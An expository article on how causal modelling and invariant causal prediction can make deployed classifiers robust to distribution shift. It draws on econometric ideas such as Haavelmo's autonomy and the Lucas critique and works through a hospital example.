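# Causal modelling as a defence against distribution shift in deployed classifiers

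## What is distribution shift, and why might causal relations outlast it?

A classifier is a program that uses a case's features to assign it to a class, such as ill or healthy. Developers fit it to past cases whose class they know and then apply it to new ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of features and labels in training and in use. A classifier that did well on its training data can start to make more mistakes when hospitals buy new equipment, populations age or official definitions of a disease change. One proposed defence is to model the causes that produce the data and to predict only from relations that should stay the same when the rest of the system changes. Economists worked out the core of this idea in the 1930s and 1940s, and machine learning researchers took it up much later.

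### How a deployed classifier loses accuracy

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer has n cases with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, picks a loss function ℓ that scores how wrong a prediction is, and searches for the predictor f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the training cases are independent draws from a distribution P, and there are enough of them given the flexibility of f, this average lies close to the expected loss under P. The predictor will then do about as well on new cases from P as it did on the training cases. But the cases it is used on come from some other distribution Q, which does not appear in the formula. ERM also gives weight to any feature that lowers the average loss, whether the feature is a cause of the label, a symptom of it, or associated with it only because of how one hospital keeps its records.

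Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, illustrates the gap with a translation program. If its developers train and test it on separate sets of United Nations documents, they measure in-domain accuracy. They can't infer from that test how accurate the program will be out of domain, which matters once they release it to users who write colloquially and in shorter sentences. Arjovsky thinks nobody can solve this problem without assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. Useful assumptions are hard to find because they must be weak enough to hold in real problems but strong enough to improve accuracy.

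The standard names for distribution shifts come from two ways of factoring the joint distribution P(X,Y) of features X and label Y. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes these shifts with medical examples. The first factorization is P(X,Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X). In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. In concept shift, P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes, as when a revised treatment protocol changes outcomes for patients with the same features. The second factorization is P(X,Y) = P(Y)·P(X|Y). In label shift, the prevalence P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but has the same symptoms at both. P(X|Y) can also change while P(Y) stays the same, as when a new scanner produces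 different images of the same pathology.

Both splits describe the same distribution, so a shift that changes only one factor in one split usually changes both factors in the other. Suppose a symptom appears in 80 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89 per cent. In a general practice where one patient in ten has the disease, it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent. P(X|Y) is the same in both places, but P(Y|X) is almost half as large in the general practice, so a classifier with a 50 per cent cut-off should change its answer.

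Real shifts rarely change only one part of P(X,Y). Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several parts usually change together, and their examples support this. A developer may train a model on body mass index measured by clinic staff, then deploy it where patients report their own weight. The move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction, which changed what the label meant. Before COVID-19 got its own diagnosis code in April 2020, hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

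Their main objection, though, is that the classical names leave out causes. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there and apply importance weighting, the textbook correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different numbers for the same patient. The investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead. A change in P(Y|X) is just as ambiguous. It can come from a change in how the outcome arises, in some unmeasured influence, or in who ends up in the data, and each needs a different repair.

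### Structural causal models and a running example

To tell such cases apart, we need a description of how the data arise. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which determines its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. An equation and the distribution of its noise term together form a mechanism. In the simplest models, the noise terms are independent of one another. This assumption fails if there is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences both the features and the label. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The direct causes of the label are its causal parents, and a feature that the label causes, as a disease causes a symptom, is an anti-causal feature.

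The following small model will serve as an example throughout. A patient has an exposure X1, say to some pollutant, a disease severity Y, and a laboratory reading X2:

X1 ~ N(0,1)

Y = X1 + noise

X2 = c·Y + noise

Both noise terms follow N(0,1) and are independent of each other and of X1. The number c is the sensitivity of the laboratory's equipment, which differs between hospitals. The hospital wants to predict Y from X1 and X2, and it classifies a patient as "severe" if the predicted severity exceeds a threshold. The graph is X1 → Y → X2, so exposure is the causal parent of severity and the reading is an anti-causal feature.

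A causal graph has consequences that one can check in data. Under the causal Markov condition, every variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables that no chain of arrows from it reaches) given its direct causes. In the example, among patients of equal severity, exposure carries no further information about the reading. If one variable A causes both B and C and nothing else links them, then B and C are associated in the population but independent at any fixed value of A. Selecting on a common effect can instead create an association between independent causes. For example, two diseases that are independent in the population may each be a ground for admission to a ward. On the ward, a patient without one of them is then more likely to have the other. This is one way a hospital's records can contain an association that no cause outside the hospital explains.

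An intervention is a change to the mechanism of one or more variables that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Someone may fix a variable at a chosen value, as an experimenter does with a drug dose, or may merely alter how it responds to its causes. The joint distribution of the example splits along the arrows:

P(X1,Y,X2) = P(X1)·P(Y|X1)·P(X2|Y)

When a hospital buys a new analyser, c changes, and only the last factor changes with it. Each value of c therefore defines an environment, a setting within which the data follow one distribution. Butler and colleagues represent such changes in the graph as a square node with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms differ between environments. In one of their graphs, smoking causes lung cancer, which causes weight loss. Wider screening would find patients before they have lost much weight, so an arrow runs from screening policy only to weight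 loss.

Now suppose c rises from 1 to 2. A patient of severity 1 used to have a reading of about 1 and now has a reading of about 2, so a classifier fitted at the old hospital will overestimate the severity of the new hospital's sick patients. But the equation for Y does not contain c, so expected severity given exposure is still X1 after the purchase. This stability is the intuition behind causal prediction, and it depends on the substantive assumption that whatever distinguishes the new hospital has not changed the mechanism of Y.

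It also requires someone to know the direction of the causal arrows. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, note that with only two variables there is no conditional independence to test, so any joint distribution fits both a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. Extra assumptions can make the direction identifiable. If the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, the data will generally fit that form in only one direction. Linear functions with Gaussian noise are the exception. The running example is of this kind, so data from one hospital could never show that exposure causes severity rather than the reverse. Comparing hospitals can help, and invariance testing, the subject of the next section, builds on such comparisons.

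### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same difficulty because they could seldom experiment. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch introduced autonomy around 1930, as Qin recounts in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics* (2014). Trygve Haavelmo, his student and colleague, developed the idea in his 1944 monograph *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. Hoover reports in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* (2012) that many regard the monograph as the founding document of modern econometrics.

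Haavelmo noted that in applied work, a few variables often seem enough to explain an economic quantity, even when theory suggests it depends on many. Economists then use the simpler relation on new data, and it breaks down. He explained this with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would give a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and a driver could rely on it. But the relation would not explain how the engine works, and it could fail as soon as any part of the car changed. Such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others.

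Suppose m equations govern an economy. We can solve them to express each of m variables as a function of quantities from outside the system, and the solved equations fit past data exactly as well as the originals. If we then replace one of the original equations with a different one, the other m − 1 still hold by construction, but in general all of the solved equations change. An intervention in a structural causal model is a replacement of this kind. An economist therefore cannot use fit to past data to decide which set of equations to trust.

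Haavelmo's model of banks gives a second example of a misleading solved relation. In the model, prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit, and a higher interest rate reduces that excess. Suppose banks habitually raise the rate whenever lending exceeds deposits, to protect their liquidity. Then the data show a positive relation between prices and interest rates. A government that relied on this relation and cut the rate to lower prices would raise them instead. The relation depends on the banks' habit, which a new interest policy would change.

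Autonomy is a matter of degree because it depends on which changes one has in mind. Haavelmo considered all the structures the economy might conceivably have, and counted a relation as more autonomous the larger the part of that class in which it would hold. No relation holds under every conceivable change, and any system of equations may follow from a more basic one. Cartwright reports in *A Case Study in Realism* that Frisch similarly took the most autonomous parts of a system to be the ones that can stay as they are when the rest of it changes. Haavelmo also separated autonomy from persistence. A fragile relation can last for decades if the things it depends on happen not to change, so a long record of success is weak evidence that it would survive a change. Years of good results at a single hospital are weak evidence about a classifier for the same reason. Haavelmo did not think that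 any formal procedure would pick out the autonomous relations, because doing so requires some knowledge of the subject.

Cartwright points out that a causal relation can be unstable. Pressing the accelerator causes a car to go faster, but this relation fails if someone rearranges the engine. The causal view offers something narrower than general stability, which is that a mechanism survives changes to *other* mechanisms. Whether the changes a classifier will meet are of that kind is an empirical question.

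Hoover finds that, apart from a contribution by Jacob Marschak in 1953, economists largely neglected autonomy until the 1970s. The American economist Robert Lucas revived the idea in 1976 with *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which attacked the use of large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Modellers estimated parameters from past data, then simulated a different tax or monetary policy with those parameters held fixed. But the parameters summarise how people behave, and people's behaviour depends on what they expect. A new policy changes what they can reasonably expect, which changes their behaviour and therefore the parameters.

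Lucas worked this through for the Phillips curve, the observed association between higher inflation and lower unemployment or higher output. In the model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. If their price goes up, their good may have become more valuable relative to others, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising, which is not. Since they cannot tell, they produce somewhat more whenever prices exceed what they expected:

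output = trend + b · (actual inflation − expected inflation)

As long as expected inflation is constant, an economist who plots output against inflation will find a stable line with slope b, and may wrongly conclude that permanently higher inflation would raise output. If a government raises average inflation permanently, sellers come to expect the higher rate, so the two terms in the bracket rise together and average output returns to trend. The slope b also falls when the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

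Lucas acknowledged that the models forecast well over short horizons, partly because forecasters kept refitting them and adjusted the intercepts to correct for recent errors. He did not object to this practice, which works while the parameters drift slowly. Someone who can refit often and faces only gradual change may therefore not need autonomous relations, but they become necessary when a prediction has to hold across an abrupt change.

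Unlike the parts of Haavelmo's car, which do not change because somebody measured the throttle, people in Lucas's economy change their behaviour in response to the policy that the model was used to choose. The same difficulty arises when people react to a classifier. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the parameters themselves depend on the policy rule, which might work for rule changes that the public had discussed and understood. In Haavelmo's terms, this is a search for a relation with more autonomy.

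### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In machine learning, the label is often a cause of the features rather than an effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movement that produces the image. A program that recognises the digit therefore predicts a cause from its effect. They argue that such anti-causal prediction is widespread in machine learning and that shift affects it differently from prediction in the causal direction.

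Schölkopf and colleagues base their argument on one principle, the independence of mechanism and input. Under this principle, if C is a cause and E is its effect, the mechanism P(E|C) contains no information about P(C), and a change in one is no reason to think that the other has changed too. Their example is splicing, the editing of genetic transcripts in a cell, where the basic machinery may be much the same in two species even though the statistics of their genomes differ. The principle is assumed rather than proved. A richer hospital may have both different patients and newer equipment, in which case the distribution of causes and a mechanism change together for a common reason. The argument is also limited to two variables with no hidden confounder.

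When a classifier predicts an effect Y from its cause X, the principle implies that P(Y|X) stays the same even if new inputs arrive with a different P(X). The old predictor therefore remains correct without any further assumption, though it may still be a poor estimate where the training data covered too little of the new range of X. The principle also implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so even a large stock of unlabelled cases does not improve the predictor. Semi-supervised learning, which tries to use such cases, is therefore pointless in this direction.

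With an anti-causal classifier, where Y causes X, P(X|Y) is the distribution that may stay stable. A change in the inputs could then come from either a change in the prevalence of the labels or a change in how the effects look. The symptom in the earlier example appears in 80 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy. Suppose 17 per cent of all patients at a new practice have it. If the symptom is as common among the ill as before, the prevalence must be (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70, or 10 per cent, and a patient with the symptom is ill with probability 47 per cent. But the symptom would also appear in 17 per cent of patients if the prevalence were 50 per cent and the cases were milder, with only 24 per cent of the ill showing it. A patient with the symptom would then be ill with probability 71 per cent. Unlabelled data from the new practice cannot distinguish between these two explanations.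 Schölkopf and colleagues show that additional assumptions about the noise and the form of the mechanism can sometimes resolve such ambiguity.

The roles reverse if we learn about the labels in the new setting. If a health authority publishes the new prevalence P′(Y), the anti-causal case becomes easy, because we can keep P(X|Y), substitute the new prevalence, and use Bayes' theorem to get the corrected P′(Y|X). In the causal direction, a change in P(Y) is ambiguous, since it may come from a change in the inputs or in the mechanism.

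In anti-causal problems, therefore, a classifier cannot simply learn P(Y|X) once and keep it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes this point about sentiment classification, assuming that a writer's sentiment generates the words. Even if people express approval and annoyance exactly as before, a change in the share of approving texts changes P(Y|X). This is a structural difficulty for invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for a single predictor that is optimal in every environment.

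In the running example, the hospital has one feature that is a cause of severity (Y), which is exposure (X1), and one that is an effect of it, which is the laboratory reading (X2). Suppose the hospital opens a branch in a more polluted district, where severe cases are more common, and uses the same analyser there. A predictor that uses exposure alone stays correct, but one that uses the laboratory reading alone now underestimates severity. A predictor that uses both features is safe against this shift, because P(Y|X1,X2) depends only on the mechanisms of Y and X2, and the move changes neither. It would no longer be safe if the branch bought a different analyser, because that would change the mechanism of X2.

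## How does invariant causal prediction find stable features?

If the mechanism that produces the label is the same in every hospital, then the label's distribution given its causal parents is also the same in every hospital. The method in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) searches for sets of features such that the label's distribution given those features is the same in every environment (here, every hospital), and uses those sets to infer which features are causal parents. The developer needs data from at least two environments, but doesn't need a causal graph or need to know which variables differ between environments.

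### The procedure and its guarantee

A set S of features is invariant if P(Y|X_S), the distribution of the label given the features in S, is the same in every environment considered. In the linear version of the method, this means that a single equation holds in all of them:

Y = μ + Σ γⱼXⱼ + ε, with the sum over the features j in S

The coefficients and the distribution of the noise ε must not differ between environments, and ε must be independent of the features in S. The features themselves can have any distribution in each environment. With p features, the procedure has three steps:

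1. For each of the 2^p subsets S, test at significance level α whether S is invariant.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Output the intersection of the accepted sets, Ŝ, which contains only the features that appear in all of them.

The empty set is one of the subsets. It is invariant if the label has the same overall distribution everywhere.

Let S* be the set of causal parents. The guarantee is that

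P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof is short. S* is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts S*, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that one of its members lacks. The developer can run thousands of tests without correcting for their number, because only the test of S* can break the guarantee. If the test wrongly accepts some other set, the output can only get smaller. Peters and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. They compute an interval for each accepted set from the pooled data and take the union, which covers the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

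The argument depends on S* being invariant, which requires several assumptions. The environments may differ through interventions on the features, but the mechanism that produces the label must stay the same. There must be no hidden confounder of the label and its parents. The variable used to sort cases into environments must not be an effect of the label, so a developer can't create two environments by splitting patients according to a symptom. The test must also have its stated error rate, which in the linear version requires the relation between the label and its parents to be linear.

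Most methods that learn causes from data assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph and none arises because two effects happen to cancel out. Joris Mooij, a commenter in the printed discussion, points out that invariant causal prediction does not need this assumption. A cancellation can make additional sets of variables invariant, but these can only remove variables from the method's output.

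### Two hospitals

In the running example, exposure X1 causes severity Y, which causes the laboratory reading X2 with sensitivity c. The sensitivity is 1 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B. We test the four subsets of {X1, X2}. With unlimited data, we can work out the best prediction of Y from each subset and the variance of the remaining error.

| Features used | Hospital A (c = 1) | Hospital B (c = 2), same exposure | Hospital B (c = 2), mean exposure 1 |
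|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, variance 2 | 0, variance 2 | 1, variance 2 |
| X1 | X1, variance 1 | X1, variance 1 | X1, variance 1 |
| X2 | 0.67·X2, variance 0.67 | 0.44·X2, variance 0.22 | 0.11 + 0.44·X2, variance 0.22 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, variance 0.5 | 0.2·X1 + 0.4·X2, variance 0.2 | 0.2·X1 + 0.4·X2, variance 0.2 |

The last row follows from Bayes' theorem. Given X1, severity Y has mean X1 and variance 1. The reading X2 measures cY with noise variance 1, so the best prediction of Y is (X1 + c·X2)/(1 + c²). The coefficients on X1 and X2 are (0.5, 0.5) at A and (0.2, 0.4) at B, so the method rejects {X1, X2}. It also rejects {X2}.

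If exposure has the same distribution at both hospitals, {X1} passes, but so does the empty set, because severity has mean 0 and variance 2 in both places. The intersection of these sets is empty, so the method identifies no cause. If the average exposure at B is 1 instead of 0, average severity also differs between the hospitals and the empty set fails. Only {X1} then passes, so the method correctly returns {X1}.

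The new analyser alone was not enough to identify X1, because a change to an effect of the label can only rule out that effect as a cause. A change to the cause is enough in this example, even without a new analyser. Suppose B uses the same analyser as A and differs only in mean exposure. Then {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass, the empty set fails, and {X2} fails because the intercept of its regression moves from 0 to 0.33. The output is again {X1}.

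### How to test a set

Real data are finite, so the developer needs a statistical test. Peters and colleagues propose two for linear models. The first uses a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. For a given set S and environment e, the developer fits a regression on the data from all the other environments, predicts the nₑ labels in e, and collects the prediction errors in a vector D. If S is invariant and the noise is Gaussian, the quantity

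D′Σ⁻¹D / (σ̂²·nₑ)

follows an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. Here n₋ₑ is the number of cases outside e, |S| is the number of features in S, and σ̂² is the noise variance estimated outside e. The matrix Σ allows for both the noise in the new cases and the error in the estimated coefficients. The developer repeats this for every environment and rejects S if any of the p-values is below α divided by the number of environments.

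Repeating the test in both directions matters even with two hospitals. Suppose we fit both features at hospital A and predict severity at B, with equal exposure. The coefficients are wrong for B, but B's more sensitive analyser compensates, so the mean squared error there is 0.5, which matches A's noise variance, and the test does not reject the set. If we instead fit at B, the noise variance is 0.2 but the mean squared error at A is 0.68, so the test rejects the set.

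The second test is faster but only approximate. The developer fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals in each environment have the same mean (with a t-test) and variance (with an F-test) as those in the other environments. With equal numbers of patients from A and B, the pooled coefficients in the example are (0.4, 0.4). The residuals average zero at both hospitals, but their variance is 0.56 at A and 0.24 at B, so the F-test rejects the set.

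### Super-exogeneity, and which changes count

Econometricians were already checking whether a conditional relation stays the same when the distribution of its inputs changes. Engle, Hendry and Richard wrote *Exogeneity* (1983) because their field had no unambiguous definition of an exogenous variable, roughly one that is determined outside the relation under study. In their strongest concept, super-exogeneity, the parameters of the model of Y given X stay the same when the distribution of X changes. In the running example, exposure is super-exogenous with respect to severity, but the laboratory reading is not. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) connects the concept to the Lucas critique and illustrates its argument with a model of British money demand.

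Invariant causal prediction tests every possible choice of conditioning variables for stability and gives an error probability for the result. Economists who test for super-exogeneity instead check whether one given conditional model is stable.

Judea Pearl thinks that the 1983 definition is flawed because it refers only to probability distributions, which do not determine what causes what. In *Exogeneity Revisited* (Pearl, 2010), he shows that a textbook version, which calls X exogenous if the parameters of P(Y|X) do not appear in P(X), can give opposite answers depending on which parameters we choose. Suppose X and Y have two values each. If we describe their joint distribution by its four cell probabilities, no variable is exogenous, because every parameter of P(Y|X) also appears in P(X). Every variable becomes exogenous if we instead use P(X = 1) and the two conditional probabilities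 of Y, since no parameter is then shared. Pearl would replace the definition with the causal condition P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x), which says that Y has the same distribution when someone sets X to x as when we merely observe X = x. He also complains that nobody had specified which changes in the distribution of X were meant.

Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez raised a similar objection to Peters and colleagues. In Dawid's example, X2 and X4 are the direct causes of Y, and X5 affects Y only through X4. If the available environments differ by interventions on X2 and on an effect of Y, then {X2, X4} and {X2, X5} are both invariant. The data do not show which set would still be invariant if someone intervened on X4. Dawid saw no reason to assume that an invariance found in the observed environments would persist in a new one.

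Peters and colleagues conceded that their exposition had been confusing and restated the theorem. If a set S* is invariant across a larger collection of environments that includes the observed ones, then the output lies within S* with probability at least 1 − α. The larger collection can include future environments that nobody has seen. But this does not make the output a safe basis for prediction, because the theorem only protects against naming false causes, and a classifier also has to avoid leaving out true ones. In Dawid's example, the output can contain at most X2, the only variable that the two invariant sets share, and a classifier that uses X2 alone will go wrong when the distribution of X4 shifts.

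### Yeast genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data from linear models in 100 settings, with 1,000 data sets per setting. It wrongly identified a variable as a cause in at most about 5 per cent of data sets, the limit it was designed to meet, while every competing method's error rate reached 40 per cent or more in some settings. Its advantage did not extend to finding the exact set of causes, where it had the highest success rate in 23 of the 100 settings, against 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

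The main application to real data used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast. The task was to find which other genes influence each gene's activity. The 160 samples of ordinary yeast formed one environment, and 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted, formed the other. The researchers divided the deletion strains into three groups and used two at a time for fitting, so that they could check a predicted cause against a deletion not used for fitting. They also left out any strain in which the target gene itself was deleted, since that would be an intervention on the label. To save computing time, they preselected ten candidate causes per gene and tested only sets of up to three.

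A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the highest or lowest 1 per cent of its normal range. By this standard, 9.2 per cent of random guesses would be correct. The method found eight effects that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four out of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. Each competing method got one or two of its eight top-ranked pairs right.

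This is good evidence that the method's positive findings are informative, though there were very few of them. There are about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, so the 9.2 per cent corresponds to roughly 800,000 effects, of which the method found six. The accuracy also depended on a strict rule that discarded genes when no set of causes fitted well. With a looser rule, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

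The second application predicts a class, namely whether a pupil later obtained a bachelor's degree. The data describe 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, with 13 attributes such as test scores, family income and parents' education. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two environments at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles. They accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes. They rejected the empty set because the share of graduates differed between the two environments. Only the 90 per cent confidence intervals for test score and father's education excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

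Several commenters were unimpressed. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, called the finding about test scores "hardly surprising" and challenged the field to produce one social science application with results that are neither trivial nor absurd. Peng Ding and Avi Feller expected all 13 attributes to be causes, in which case identifying two of them helps little. Peters and colleagues supported VanderWeele's challenge and agreed that researchers should treat the output with caution in the social sciences.

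The economists Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton criticised the design. Labour economists have long used distance to college because they think it affects who attends, but the method requires that distance have no direct effect on the label. Parents who value education may also choose to live near a college. If distance did have a direct effect, a sufficiently powerful test would have rejected every set. The test accepted 1,565 sets, so either any direct effect is small or the test was too weak to detect it, and we cannot tell which from the data.

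### Empty outputs and too many subsets

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the output easily collapses to the empty set when the environments involve too few interventions. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models, given unlimited data, some kinds of variation are enough to recover all the causal parents. These include a separate intervention on every feature, or a single second environment in which the noise of every feature changes by a random amount. Peter Thwaites asked how likely unknown interventions are to be of these kinds. The reply was that the guarantee against false causes holds whatever the interventions are, which is true but doesn't help a developer whose output is empty.

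The method's output can be empty for two reasons. In the first hospital comparison, the empty set passed the test, which means the environments were too similar to reveal anything. In other cases, the test rejects every set, and the method reports an empty output by convention. This is a sign that an assumption has failed, perhaps because the label's mechanism changed. Niels Richard Hansen objected that a single bad environment is enough to cause this, even if some set is nearly invariant and would be useful.

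Qingyuan Zhao and three colleagues at Stanford applied invariant causal prediction to data on 11 signalling proteins from ordinary cells and cells under nine kinds of intervention. The method rejected every set of candidate causes for nine of the proteins. For the other two, it identified three causes in total, only one of which was a known link. In their reply, Peters and colleagues attributed the poor results to interventions that had acted directly on the protein under study. They recommended running the method on every pair of environments and combining the discoveries, with a correction for the number of pairs. A pair that includes an environment with such an intervention will usually yield no discoveries, but the other pairs still can. They reported that the results of this approach agreed reasonably well with the presumed network.

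The number of subsets is a separate obstacle. Thirteen features have 8,192 subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. The search can stop early if the empty set passes or if two accepted sets share no features, because the output is then certain to be empty. A search that returns any features has to test every subset. The developer can limit the size of the sets, or first discard features that seem useless for prediction. If this screening keeps all the causal parents with probability 1 − α, the guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

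Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even when relations are linear and the covariances are known exactly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always solve such a problem in time polynomial in the number of features. The problem remains NP-hard when the data identify a unique answer. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant features, a fast approximation such as the lasso predicts well even if it picks some wrong features. Gu and colleagues show that approximation does not avoid the difficulty here, because even a reasonably accurate estimate of the invariant predictor is hard to compute.

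### Hidden variables and selected patients

An unmeasured cause of the label does not invalidate invariant causal prediction if it is unrelated to the measured causes and has the same distribution in every environment, because it then acts as part of the noise. Jason Fine and Michael Hudgens doubted that these conditions are realistic for human populations, which differ in many unmeasured ways, and thought the method was better suited to laboratory experiments.

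With a hidden confounder, S* may no longer be invariant and the guarantee can fail. Peters and colleagues show that if faithfulness holds, every feature in the output is still a cause of the label, though perhaps an indirect one. Suppose X1 causes X2, X2 causes Y, and a hidden variable influences both X2 and Y. If the environments differ in X1, the method can output X1 and miss the direct cause X2. The preprint also describes a version for hidden confounders, which requires only that Y − Σ γⱼXⱼ have the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary regression can't find the coefficients γⱼ, and a brute-force search takes time exponential in the number of features.

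Selection is more dangerous because it can make the method name a feature as a cause when it isn't one. Linbo Wang, Shizhe Chen and Ali Shojaie point out that this can happen when the feature and the label are associated only through selection, like the two diseases on the hospital ward. Peters and colleagues replied that predictions from such a feature remain valid as long as the same selection operates in every future environment. This may be acceptable for a classifier used only on the ward, but the association disappears if the hospital starts using the classifier on people who have not been admitted.

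Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2016), in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, explain why the method's caution appealed to them despite such problems. Statisticians have long distrusted programs that infer causes from data, because the assumptions may be badly wrong and are hard to check with the data available. A method that usually returns nothing when its assumptions fail is easier to trust than one that always produces a graph. But this caution also means that the method often finds few features for a classifier to use, and it has done poorly on benchmarks of tabular data.

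### Curved relations and class labels

If the true relation is curved, a linear test may reject the causal parents, because the best-fitting straight line can change when the feature values shift between environments. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, therefore restate invariance without an equation, requiring Y to be independent of the environment given X_S. The environment can then be a continuous variable such as time. Later work has adapted the method to sequential data.

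No known useful test of conditional independence keeps its promised error rate for every possible distribution, so the method's guarantee depends on how well the chosen test suits the data. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared several tests in simulations. The one that worked reliably across the widest range of settings fits a flexible model to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in each environment. All the tests had trouble when there were more than two causes to find.

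Heinze-Deml and colleagues also found a way to get information from some empty outputs. When two features are highly correlated, each may be able to stand in for the other, so that one accepted set contains only the first and another only the second. The intersection then omits both. But if every accepted set contains at least one of the two, the developer can still conclude that at least one is a cause. The researchers applied the nonlinear method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine candidate causes, including infant mortality and mortality under the age of five. The method identified child mortality as a key cause of fertility, in agreement with earlier demographic research on Iran.

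When the label is a class, the definition of an invariant set and the proof of the guarantee stay the same, but the linear equation with additive noise no longer applies. Peters and colleagues suggest fitting a logistic regression to the pooled data and testing whether the residuals, the differences between the actual class and the predicted probability, have the same mean in each environment. They used this test for the college data, but it can miss large changes. Suppose the hospitals in the running example have the same distribution of exposure and call every patient of above-average severity "severe". By symmetry, the residuals then average zero at both hospitals for every set of features. The test would therefore accept all four subsets, even though the reading is much more informative at B.

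Andrew Davison proposed a stricter test in the discussion. The developer fits one logistic regression to the pooled data and a separate one in each environment, and rejects the set if the separate models fit better by more than chance would explain. This would detect the change in the coefficients between A and B. The test's error rate is correct only in large samples. Peters and colleagues had found conditions under which the method would recover all the causes in linear Gaussian models, but Davison could not find conditions under which it would recover all the causes of a class.

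## What does a causal predictor guarantee, and at what cost in accuracy?

Worst-case risk is the largest expected error over a stated class of possible shifts. A theorem shows that if interventions can change the features in any way, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than one that uses all the causal parents of the label and nothing else. Many real shifts are milder, though, and under a mild shift this causal predictor gives up accuracy for unnecessary protection. Several methods therefore aim for less protection than the causal predictor provides and better accuracy under mild shifts.

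### The worst-case theorem

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state the theorem for linear models. The causal coefficients are the vector b that minimises

max E_P[(Y − b′X)²], with the maximum over all distributions P in a class 𝒫

The class 𝒫 contains every distribution that an intervention of any strength on the features can produce. The causal coefficients are those in the label's equation, with zeros for all features that are not parents of the label.

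In the running example, exposure X1 causes severity Y, which causes the reading X2 = c·Y + noise, so the causal predictor is X1. To prove the theorem here, it is enough to consider one new hospital whose broken analyser returns pure noise, so that c = 0. Any predictor aX1 + bX2 has a mean squared error there of (1 − a)² + 1 + b², which is at least 1 and equals 1 only if a = 1 and b = 0. The causal predictor has an error of 1 at every value of c, so every other predictor has a higher worst-case risk.

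The same reasoning works in general. An adversary who must leave P(Y|X_S) unchanged but can change everything else can make the features outside S useless, so the best anyone can do is predict from S. The other features cannot affect the error of a predictor that ignores them. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves the result for any invariant set S, of which the causal parents are one example.

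*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that the causal function minimises worst-case risk even if the class of shifts includes no extreme ones, as long as it contains at least one intervention that makes the features independent of everything else that affects the label. The broken analyser is one such intervention.

### What the guarantee needs

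A causal predictor's guarantee requires the mechanism that generates the label to be the same in the new setting as in training. A developer cannot establish this from the training environments, as Dawid's objection to invariant causal prediction made clear. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nobody can prove anything useful about an unseen environment without an assumption like this.

The developer must also have measured all the causal parents. If a missing parent is associated with a measured feature, that feature's coefficient in an ordinary regression includes part of the missing parent's effect. The regression's predictions then become wrong when an intervention breaks the association. Instrumental variables, described below, can sometimes recover the right coefficients even without the missing parent.

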